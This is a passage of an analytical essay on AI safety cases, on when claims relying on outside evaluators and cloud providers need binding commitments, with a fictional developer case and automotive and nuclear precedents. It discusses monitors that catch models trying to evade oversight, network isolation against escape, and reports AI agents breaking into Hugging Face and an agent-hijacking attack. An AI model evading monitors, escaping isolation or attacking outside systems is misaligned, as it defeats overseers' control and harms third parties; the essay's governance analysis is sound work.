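# Binding commitments from external evaluators and compute providers in AI safety cases

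## Safety cases and the outside organisations they depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear engineers wrote the first ones, and companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now write them too. The developer, the company that trains the model and signs the case, rarely controls everything the case describes. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence, may have run the decisive test, and a compute provider may own the data centre where the model runs.

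A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for instance that a coding model is safe for the developer's own engineers to use on a network with no internet connection. Narrower claims would together make that claim true, such as that the model rarely tries to evade its monitors and could not reach the internet if it tried. These claims rest on evidence such as test results, design documents and logs. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, but people tend to leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from researchers at York, cites one framework for AI safety cases that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A developer makes the same mistake when it attaches an outside test report to a claim without explaining why the report is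 enough to support it.

A test report records what somebody ran and what came out. The testers may have no view on whether the result is good enough for a particular use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frontier safety policies, in which developers state in advance when they will evaluate their models and under what conditions they will halt development or deployment. These policies apply to models that do not exist yet. A safety case covers one system in one use, and its authors have to argue that the conditions for proceeding are actually met.

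The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and people working on car automation, healthcare and high-rise buildings have since taken them up. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers in these fields begin the case at the design stage and revise it until the system goes out of service. A badly done case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a file that confirms a decision already made.

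Safety cases are new to AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of this work, mainly because AI researchers mostly wait until a model exists and then argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. If they are right, outside organisations matter more than they would if a safety case covered only the model's release, because a case that stays open until the model is retired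 may depend on a cloud company's conduct for years.

OpenAI took up safety cases for training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader's scores strengthen the behaviour that scored well.) In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation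 of misalignment incidents, in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

This is far from a finished method. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, only training. Their approval rules are fairly strict. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the post, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers it lists (a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety, the chief scientist) all work for the developer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the guidelines a good list but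 doubted that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### What evaluators and compute providers contribute

An evaluator contributes a finding. On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is the easiest to read as a piece of a safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the alignment or control mechanisms placed on them. OpenAI phrased the four things they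 will assess as claims:

- training did not incentivise subversion;
- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI could use any of these as a claim in its argument, supported by Apollo's finding. The claim would then be a dependency, which is a claim in the safety case that is true only if an outside party's work was sound or the party acts in a certain way. This one would depend on the soundness of Apollo's work. Apollo's staff would need to have had the right version of the model, enough access, and a test that would have caught the behaviour if it had been there.

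Transluce's staff, by contrast, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Their finding will concern the quality of OpenAI's evidence, and only indirectly the model. Both engagements are short, and a developer that keeps training the model after the evaluators leave has to argue that their finding still applies.

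A compute provider contributes conduct, and has to keep it up. Its part in the argument usually comes under four heads.

Isolation is the safeguard that most visibly depends on outside organisations. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, inside virtual machines (software that separates a workload from the physical computer it runs on) and behind "network and cloud perimeters" that isolate the whole cluster. When a developer rents its machines, the compute provider's staff normally run the layer below the virtual machines and part of the network around them. Physical security comes next, since a person who can reach the servers may be able to copy the model or tamper with the equipment.

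The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of what agents did in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. If the storage is a rented service, the provider's software enforces the write-once rule, and the provider's administrators run that software.

A safety claim can depend on a compute provider's continued service. Help Net Security describes a monitoring system at OpenAI that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If the provider withdraws capacity and the monitoring stops while the model keeps running, the claim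 that the model is monitored becomes false.

A compute provider mainly contributes security. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate disciplines, despite efforts to join them. The person judging the safety case may therefore be a poor judge of the provider's evidence.

### The ladder of commitment

Outside parties can stand behind their contribution with four levels of commitment, each firmer than the last. The useful question at each level is who could make the party keep its word.

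The weakest kind of commitment is a statement of intent: a public pledge, memorandum or policy that nobody can enforce as a contract. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company's oversight bodies to hold it to the pledge, but they could do little more than ask. In a passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni recalled that in his last week evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

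The agreements that followed were narrower. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told reporters that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may well do so, but only the access that evaluators actually had can support a finding in a safety case, whatever was pledged.

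A statement of intent can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers. But this is a remedy for deception, and a developer can't use it to make a cloud provider keep a server isolated.

A contract between the developer and the evaluator or compute provider is a stronger commitment, but as a rule only the parties can enforce it. English and American law both let an outsider sue in some circumstances, chiefly where the contract was meant to benefit that outsider, but a regulator or member of the public who reads the safety case would normally have no such right. The parties can also amend the contract, or let a breach pass, without telling anyone. The developer has a reason to keep quiet about a breach, because proving that its cloud provider broke the isolation promise means admitting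 that its own safety case was wrong.

A developer's contract with an outside organisation may also cover only part of their planned work together. OpenAI's November announcement includes both firm and looser engagements. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was only "preliminarily agreed" and awaited a settled scope, and OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to do a longer review in early 2027. A developer that listed either as forthcoming evidence would be citing a statement of intent, even though it had a signed agreement with the same organisation for other work.

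The third rung is an undertaking that the outside party gives to a regulator or to the public. A regulator can enforce an undertaking if the law gives it the power. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, settles many cases by consent order, and a company that breaks one faces civil penalties in court. An undertaking to the public needs a legal form that gives particular people a right to sue. One such form in English law is the deed poll, which a single party signs and the people it benefits can enforce. Companies routinely give undertakings to competition and consumer regulators, but it is hard to find an evaluator or a cloud provider that has given one about a frontier model.

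Statutory duty is at the top. It binds a party whether or not that party agreed to it. The authority named in the statute can enforce it, but private people can do so only where the statute allows it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the state's attorney general enforces, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These obligations fall on developers, and a cloud provider does not acquire them by renting out the machines.

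A less binding commitment can support a claim better than a more binding one. For example, a contract requiring the compute provider to report any change to the network within a day may support an isolation claim better than a broad statutory duty to take reasonable security measures.

A promise always has to come from the party whose conduct is at issue, so a developer cannot make one on a third party's behalf. The two parties' promises are easy to confuse because developers announce them together. OpenAI linked its four evaluator agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, under the accord, "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". None of the four evaluators signed the accord, so any obligations they have must come from their own agreements.

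In December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Even if every developer accepted the rule, it would not bind evaluators or data-centre owners.

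### Kestrin, Aldermoor and Brackwater

A fictional developer makes the problem concrete. Kestrin has trained a coding model, K4, and wants its 400 engineers to use it for six months on a cluster with no internet connection. It rents the cluster from a cloud provider, Brackwater. It also hired an external evaluator, Aldermoor, to test whether K4 tries to get round its monitors. Kestrin's draft safety case contains five claims that depend on one or the other:

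1. K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors. The evidence is Aldermoor's report on a version of K4 that Kestrin has since trained further.
2. K4 cannot reach the internet. Brackwater's engineers configure the outer network.
3. Nobody can carry off a copy of K4. Brackwater guards the building.
4. After an incident, investigators could reconstruct what K4 did. The logs sit in Brackwater's write-once storage.
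5. The monitors run whenever K4 runs. Brackwater supplies the machines for both.

Aldermoor delivered its report and its engagement is over. It never agreed to let Kestrin rely on the report in a safety case, or to tell Kestrin if it later found a fault in the test. Nobody at Brackwater knows about the safety case. The company sold Kestrin its ordinary service on its standard terms, which offer a partial refund for downtime, and it has a web page describing guards and locked cages.

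Kestrin's draft nevertheless says, "Brackwater will keep the cluster isolated and will report any change within 24 hours." Kestrin's head of safety signed it, but Brackwater did not. Suppose a Brackwater engineer opens a route to the internet during maintenance and forgets to close it. Claim 2 would then be false, but the engineer would have broken no promise to report the change, and Kestrin might not find out for weeks.

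Barring Kestrin from citing Aldermoor and Brackwater because neither has promised anything about these claims seems too strict. Aldermoor did run the test, and Kestrin can read the method and repeat part of it. Kestrin can also probe the network from inside the cluster every night and judge the result for itself. But these probes can't show what Brackwater's staff will do tomorrow or who walked through the server hall today. Kestrin has to work out which of the five claims it can support by its own checking and which need Aldermoor's or Brackwater's own word.

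## Deciding which dependencies need a binding undertaking

Kestrin can start by considering, for each claim in its draft, how the outside party behind the claim could fail. The party may have made a mistake in work it has already done, or it may stop working, change its mind, or learn of a problem and stay silent. If any of these would make the claim false or unsupported, Kestrin should list the claim as a dependency.

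Some claims first need to be split into their separate dependencies. For example, the claim that K4 cannot reach the internet holds only if Brackwater's engineers configured the outer network correctly, keep it closed through every maintenance job, and never open a route for their own convenience. Kestrin also relies on Brackwater to tell it if anyone opens one. These dependencies should be listed separately because they fail in different ways and Kestrin can do different things about each.

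### The four kinds of dependency

Every item on the list belongs to one of four kinds:

- A finished finding is work that the outside party has completed, such as Aldermoor's test. Nothing Aldermoor does next month can change whether the test was sound.
- Continuing work is something the party has to keep doing, such as guarding a building or running a monitoring service.
- Restraint means not doing something that the party could do, such as copying the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself).
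- Notice of trouble means telling the developer about an event that could make another claim false.

Sorting the dependencies matters because some failures are much easier to see than others. Everyone at Kestrin knows within seconds if Brackwater cuts the power, but if a technician copies K4, the original stays in place and nothing looks different. A missed warning is in some ways worse, because Kestrin also receives no warning when all is well.

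Kestrin's five claims turn into at least eight dependencies:

| Dependency | Kind | How Kestrin would learn of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor's test of K4 was sound | Finished finding | By reading the method and repeating part of the test |
| Aldermoor will report any fault it later finds in the test | Notice of trouble | Only by finding the fault itself |
| Brackwater keeps the outer network closed | Continuing work | By probing from inside, up to a day late |
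| Brackwater will report any change to the network | Notice of trouble | Only by finding the change itself |
| Brackwater keeps intruders out of the server hall | Continuing work | From Brackwater's own records, if it shares them |
| Brackwater's staff do not copy K4 | Restraint | Probably never |
| Brackwater's administrators do not alter the logs | Restraint | By comparing the logs with digital fingerprints stored elsewhere |
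| Brackwater keeps supplying machines for the monitors | Continuing work | At once, if the monitors send a regular signal |

### The strict rule

The simplest policy would be to bar a developer from citing any outside party that has not given its own binding undertaking. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Every claim in a safety case needs adequate support.
2. The developer does not control the outside party.
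3. Without a binding undertaking from that party, the developer has no adequate ground to predict its conduct.
4. So the developer may not cite the party without such an undertaking.

The rule is easy to apply, and applying it would have caught the worst sentence in Kestrin's draft, in which Kestrin promised that Brackwater would report changes within 24 hours.

No AI-specific standard or guidance appears to set this rule. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes an independent third party reviewing the developer's case before it goes to decision-makers, but this review only checks the argument and doesn't commit anyone to future conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of frontier developers, describes the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent". Most developers that grant access to non-public information do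 so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. A standards body might eventually write a rule. In September, thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form such a body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Feakins and colleagues object in principle to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because the safety case method comes from a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves each developer to argue how it has met them. A flat ban on citing certain parties would be a fixed standard, so the strict rule has to be justified by its own argument.

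Every claim in a safety case needs adequate support, but how much it needs depends on how much else depends on it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as work that can "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. If Kestrin's own tests already establish that K4 rarely evades its monitors, and Aldermoor's report only adds evidence, Kestrin could lose the report and keep the claim. But a developer that calls an outside report supplementary when asked about undertakings should not also present it as decisive evidence.

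The developer does not control the outside party, but it usually controls something closely related. A legal commentary on Mondaq discusses a similar dispute between sellers of AI agents and their customers. Sellers often refuse to make commitments because another company owns the underlying model. The commentary suggests asking which commitments a seller can reasonably make. A seller can't guarantee the model's every decision, but it controls what the agents may do and what records they leave. Similarly, Kestrin can't supervise Brackwater's engineers, but it decides what K4 may do, who holds the encryption keys and whether K4 runs at all.

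A developer has the least control where an outside party can change something the developer cannot see. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* points out that a model bought from a supplier can start behaving differently without it being obvious what changed or why, which limits both what the buyer can promise and what it can test before launch. A developer that rents a network has much the same problem.

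The argument's third premise is wrong. A developer can rely on a finished finding without predicting anyone's conduct. Relying on future conduct does require a prediction, but a promise is only one possible basis for that prediction. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that an undertaking would supply the missing basis, which it often would not.

### Grounds other than a promise

Finished tests are the clearest exception to the strict rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier developers, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders examine how a developer tested its own model and whether the results support its conclusions. They can repeat the tests or review the method. Kestrin can check Aldermoor's report in the same way. If the method is sound and a rerun gives similar numbers, a binding undertaking from Aldermoor would add little.

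However, Kestrin can only judge what Aldermoor wrote down. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers wrote that the output of these agents was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Readers can discount the findings for this only because the investigators disclosed how they worked.

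Reading the method can also show that some of the evidence is circular. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI cited a finding that rested on its own attestation, it would be relying on its own statement as evidence.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one stops holding. Kestrin has trained K4 further since Aldermoor's test, so one assumption has already stopped holding. If Aldermoor discovers a bug in its scoring code next month, Kestrin will want to know, and Aldermoor would have to notify it because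 the old report can't reveal the bug.

Claims about a provider's future conduct are harder to support without a promise. Brackwater has good commercial reasons not to copy its customers' models, because it would probably lose many customers if it became known for doing so. That is a decent basis for predicting company policy, but a much weaker one for predicting what a disgruntled technician will do or whether an engineer will remember to close a route after maintenance. Concern for its reputation may even make a provider less likely to give notice of an embarrassing mistake, since keeping quiet can protect its good name.

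General law has a similar gap. Copying K4 without permission would probably count as misappropriating a trade secret, even without a promise from Brackwater. But an engineer who forgets to close a route has not misappropriated anything, and if no personal data is involved, Brackwater may have no legal duty to tell its customer about the mistake unless the contract creates one.

A developer might instead design its safeguards so that no single failure is serious. OpenAI describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm or raise an alarm. Kestrin might not need Brackwater's promise about the network if it could show that its monitors would stop K4 before the model did any damage online.

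This works when the layers fail separately, but Kestrin's may not. Brackwater runs the outer network, stores the logs and supplies the monitors' machines, so one intrusion or billing dispute could disable all three. There may also be fewer spare layers during training. OpenAI says it depends more heavily on monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) in that period because it is less certain of the model's alignment.

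The best substitute for a promise is a check that the developer runs itself. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet and escape their security boundaries. Kestrin could run simple probes every few minutes and shut K4 down as soon as one gets through. It could also check some of what Brackwater has installed by asking for hardware attestation, a signed report from a chip showing which software is running on a machine.

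But a check can replace a promise only for failures that it detects in time. With a nightly probe, K4 could have an open route to the internet for almost 24 hours before anyone found out, and no network probe would detect a technician copying a disk.

The Mondaq commentary recommends that buyers and sellers of AI agents first work out which risks they can reduce through design, such as access controls, monitoring and human review. The contract can then make somebody responsible for maintaining those protections and allocate the remaining risk. This order seems right for safety cases too, because a developer that starts with the contract may spend months negotiating a promise that design changes could have made unnecessary.

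### Parties that cannot promise much

Government institutes test many frontier models, and they may be unable to bind themselves as the strict rule requires. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the agreements' full text was not public and that the press release gave no enforcement mechanism and no consequences for disregarding the results.

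The main commitment she described, that the companies would share their models with the institute, was also of little use for a safety case. A developer that wants to cite the institute's work would need a promise from the institute, for instance to report any fault it later finds in its test.

The law also limits what governments can promise. They routinely sign contracts, but courts are reluctant to let them bargain away their freedom to act in the public interest. In the English case of *The Amphitrite* (1921), British officials had assured Swedish shipowners that their ship would be free to leave port, and then refused to let it go. The court held that the assurance was not an enforceable contract. In the United States, federal law generally prevents officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so an agency can't normally offer to cover a developer's losses without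 limit. A new administration can also give an institute a different job.

The strict rule would therefore exclude some of the best-informed testers, who may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. It seems better to let developers cite an institute's finished findings, which can be judged on their method, but to exclude any claim from the safety case that depends on the institute testing again or issuing a warning.

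For small evaluators, the problem is money. Transluce, a nonprofit that is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, could hardly accept liability for a catastrophe. If safety cases required evaluators to do so, only large firms could afford to evaluate frontier models, and those firms would not necessarily be the best at it.

But an undertaking can govern conduct without guaranteeing compensation. Aldermoor could promise to keep its test records for a year and to tell Kestrin within three days if it finds a serious fault. Kestrin could enforce this as a contract even if Aldermoor's liability were capped at its fee. The low cap would weaken Aldermoor's incentive a little, but Kestrin needs the warning far more than the damages. Brundage and colleagues also suggest safe harbours, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith. Only auditors that followed established best practices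 would qualify, so careless ones would stay liable.

A duty to report faults constrains the evaluator without giving the developer any say over the findings. Some critics worry that other contract terms make evaluators less independent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams and can choose which staff the teams speak to. These are good reasons to distrust a contract that lets the developer steer the work.

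Even a duty to give notice could do harm if the developer heard about the fault first and could forbid the evaluator from telling anyone else. The contract should leave the evaluator free to go to a regulator or the developer's board. Brundage and colleagues also recommend making financial ties public and standardising the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

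### What a promise cannot do

If Brackwater signs a contract promising to keep the cluster isolated, Kestrin might make the opposite mistake and cite the contract as proof that the cluster is isolated. The contract is evidence that Brackwater made a promise, but whether the network is closed depends on what Brackwater's engineers do.

People break promises, often by accident. The engineer who forgets to close a route has probably never read the contract. The penalty for breaking the promise may also be small. Brackwater's partial refund for downtime is trivial next to the harm an escaped model could do. The Mondaq commentary describes how, when cloud computing was new, suppliers that relied on large cloud providers tried to limit their own liability. Some wanted to exclude cloud outages from their service guarantees, or to cap the customer's remedy at whatever they recovered from the cloud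 provider. Customers pushed back, but a developer should expect similar terms in a first draft.

A government can override a promise that both parties want to keep. A court may order a provider to hand over data, and sanctions may force it to drop a customer. Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm, reports on its blog that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models and moved to other suppliers after Anthropic declined to modify certain safeguards. This illustrates how quickly a political decision can cut off a service that somebody depends on, although it is not direct evidence about cloud contracts because the dispute was between a supplier and a customer.

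Insolvency can also stop a promise from being kept. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can usually reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, which leaves the customer with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. An English liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract with much the same result. If another company buys the data centre, the buyer's staff may not know about Kestrin or the promise.

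A promise is still worth having because, before signing, somebody at Brackwater has to learn that Kestrin's safety case depends on the outer network, decide whether the company can keep that network closed, and make someone responsible for doing so. Making Brackwater's staff aware of the safety case may improve safety more than the right to sue does.

All this suggests a narrower rule. A developer needs an outside party's own binding undertaking when three conditions hold together:

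1. The claim concerns what the party will do, refrain from doing or report in the future.
2. The safety case would fail without the claim.
3. The developer cannot prevent a failure by its own means, or detect one early enough to act.

Reputation and general law can add support, but where all three conditions hold they are too weak to support the claim alone. An undertaking isn't enough alone either, so the developer should add whatever partial check it can and plan for a breach. If the party won't sign, the developer has to redesign the system, restrict its use or drop the claim. Cloud computing offers a precedent for restricting use. The Mondaq commentary notes that companies at first often moved only work that suited the available controls into the cloud, and moved more critical functions as the controls and contracts improved.

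### Five cases

The easiest case is a completed capability report. Say an evaluator tested whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, found that it could not, and moved on to other work. The developer can cite the result without an undertaking if it can inspect the method and show that the result still applies to the current version of the model. The developer should also set an expiry date for the result, since better tools and prompting can make a model more capable without further training.

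The developer may also depend on the evaluator to report faults it later finds in the test. A developer that can repeat the test can look for faults itself, but evaluators sometimes keep their test questions secret so that they don't leak into training data. If the developer can't rerun the test and the safety case would fail without the result, the developer needs the evaluator's binding promise to report any serious fault it finds.

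Ongoing outside monitoring nearly always needs a binding undertaking. If Kestrin hires a firm to read K4's transcripts every night and report any attempt to evade the monitors, it depends on the firm both to keep reading and to report what it finds. The firm should commit, in a contract that Kestrin can enforce, to how much it will read, how quickly it will report and how much notice it will give before stopping. Kestrin can check the firm's work by planting fake incidents among the transcripts. It can also require a signal each morning that the review is complete, and stop K4 if no signal arrives.

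Most of OpenAI's November agreements would not support a claim of continuing monitoring, because they are mainly for assessments with an end date. Goodfire's work comes closest, since the company says its tools will monitor training runs. According to thezvi, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. That could be valuable, but a safety case could cite it as continuing monitoring only if Goodfire had agreed to keep monitoring and to report what it found.

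The strict rule is most nearly right when a safety case depends on a cloud operator's restraint. If Brackwater's staff copied K4's weights, Kestrin would probably never know. Encryption helps while the weights are in storage, but a machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and how much a provider's staff can reach at that point is disputed. If the safety case depends on nobody stealing K4, Kestrin needs Brackwater's own undertaking not to copy the weights and to limit which staff can reach the machines. Brackwater should also undertake to give Kestrin the access records to check. Some risk will remain, and the safety case should list it as an assumption.

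The provider's right to end service needs different treatment, because using it breaks no promise. Brackwater is unlikely to give up this right, and Kestrin may not need it to. Kestrin claims that the monitors run whenever K4 runs. If it builds the system so that K4 stops as soon as the monitors' signal disappears, Brackwater can withdraw every machine tomorrow and the claim will still be true. Kestrin will lose some work, which is a commercial problem.

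Two safety problems would remain after the shutdown. Investigators may still need the logs, and copies of K4 may still be on Brackwater's disks. Kestrin can keep a second copy of the logs with someone else, but it needs Brackwater's undertaking to delete the weights because it will no longer have access to the machines. Shutting down is also not always safe. If a hospital had come to rely on a model, the model's developer would need a long notice period and a tested replacement.

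A developer can cite the finding of a government institute's test but should not expect a binding promise about the future. This matters because further analysis can overturn a finding that a safety case cites. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, it found two new security vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. Its staff later combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

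OpenAI learned of the later result through a voluntary collaboration. Another developer may not be told, because an institute can run short of staff or withhold a finding for national security reasons. Institutes also make mistakes. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, reports that the UK institute had an incident of its own and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its conduct. A developer that cites an institute's test should therefore record the date and model version, repeat what it can of the test, and never treat the institute's later silence as evidence that the finding still holds.

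## What safety engineering and audit standards require

Other industries have faced Kestrin's problem for decades. Carmakers buy most of their electronics from suppliers, nuclear plants buy valves, businesses rent software, and companies selling shares rely on accountants and engineers to vouch for their figures. All of them follow rules about when they may rely on someone else's work. The rules differ a good deal on whether the other party must promise anything, sign anything, or even know that its work is being relied on.

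### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means safety from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A carmaker might buy its braking controller from a supplier that buys the chip inside it from another company. Neither supplier has access to the design of the whole car, and the carmaker can't inspect the chip's internal design.

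Part 8 of the standard covers this kind of shared development. The customer first has to judge whether the supplier is capable of the work. Its request for a quotation must ask the supplier to comply with the standard and must pass on the safety requirements for the part. The two companies then draw up a development interface agreement, which settles:

- who the safety manager is on each side;
- which company carries out each safety activity;
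- what documents and evidence they will exchange;
- what numerical targets for hardware faults the supplier has to meet, so that the whole system can meet its own.

They should do this early, while it is still cheap to discover that each company thought the other was testing something.

The supplier must warn the customer of anything that may stop it from meeting the agreement, and report safety problems found in its own or its subcontractors' work. If the supplier can't meet one of the safety requirements, the companies must re-examine the design. They also need an agreement covering production and the years afterwards that requires each company to promptly report any safety-related event it learns about.

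ISO 26262 itself doesn't give anyone a right to sue. A development interface agreement becomes binding, and the carmaker can enforce it, when the parties make it part of their contract, for example by attaching it to the purchase terms. A carmaker that skips the agreement doesn't break the law just by doing so, but it can't properly claim that it developed the part in line with the standard. That could hurt the carmaker in a lawsuit over a crash, where the standard may serve as evidence of good engineering practice.

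Kestrin and Brackwater never had this conversation. If they had, they would have had to write down which company checks the outer network after maintenance, and they might well have discovered that neither did.

An interface agreement suits a part made to order. A chip maker that sells to fifty carmakers can't negotiate with each of them before it designs the chip. Part 10, the standard's volume of guidance, describes how to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context", meaning a component that its maker designs without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The work goes in four steps:

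1. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how customers will use the part, what will surround it, and what safety requirements it will have to meet.
2. It develops and tests the part against those assumed requirements.
3. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, compares each assumption with the real design.
4. If an assumption is false, the integrator changes the vehicle or the supplier changes the part, and whoever makes the change works out what else it affects.

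A chip maker may assume, for instance, that a separate circuit will reset the chip if it freezes. If the carmaker leaves out that circuit, the chip maker's safety analysis no longer supports the carmaker's claim, even if the chip itself has no faults. The carmaker, as the integrator, is responsible for finding this out. The chip maker has promised nothing about any particular car and contributes only an honest and complete list of its assumptions.

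Aldermoor's report is rather like one of these chips. Aldermoor tested one version of K4, with certain tools and a certain monitor, and its staff spent a limited time trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the report listed these conditions as assumptions, Kestrin could check each one without asking Aldermoor for anything more. (Safety engineers have a modular notation for arguments that borrow claims in this way.) Kestrin has since trained K4 further, so the first assumption no longer holds, and Kestrin would have to repeat the test or show that the training made no difference.

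This scheme fits Brackwater's network badly. A chip changes little after delivery, but Brackwater's engineers may reconfigure the network at any time, so even if Kestrin confirms every assumption, some could be false the next day.

### Nuclear suppliers

American nuclear law puts the heaviest duties on suppliers, and it also has the most carefully worked-out procedure for buying from a supplier that has accepted none of them. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, Appendix B to Part 50 governs how the company that builds or runs a nuclear plant controls what it buys, and Part 21, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), governs who has to report a defect.

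Under Appendix B, a licence applicant may delegate quality assurance to contractors but stays responsible for it. The applicant must write its quality requirements into its procurement documents and, where necessary, require contractors and subcontractors to run their own quality programmes. It must also check its purchases by evaluating suppliers before choosing them, inspecting at their premises or examining goods on delivery. Before anyone installs or uses material or equipment, the plant must have documents on site showing that it meets the requirements. If Kestrin followed the same timing rule, none of its 400 engineers could open K4 until Kestrin had Brackwater's evidence about the network on file.

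When work can't be inspected after it is finished, Appendix B requires the company to monitor the methods, equipment and people instead. Similarly, Kestrin can't inspect a copy of K4 that a technician has already carried home on a disk, but it could review who holds keys to the server hall and what they did there.

Part 21, which rests on a 1974 statute, also places a duty on suppliers themselves. Directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply components for licensed nuclear facilities must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they get information that reasonably indicates a defect serious enough to create a substantial safety hazard. Such a hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public.

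The process starts with a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the procurement document. Within 60 days of discovering a deviation, the supplier must either determine whether it could create a substantial safety hazard or send the NRC an interim report. If it could, the supplier must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. The NRC must receive an initial notification within two days after that, preferably by fax, and a written report within 30 days.

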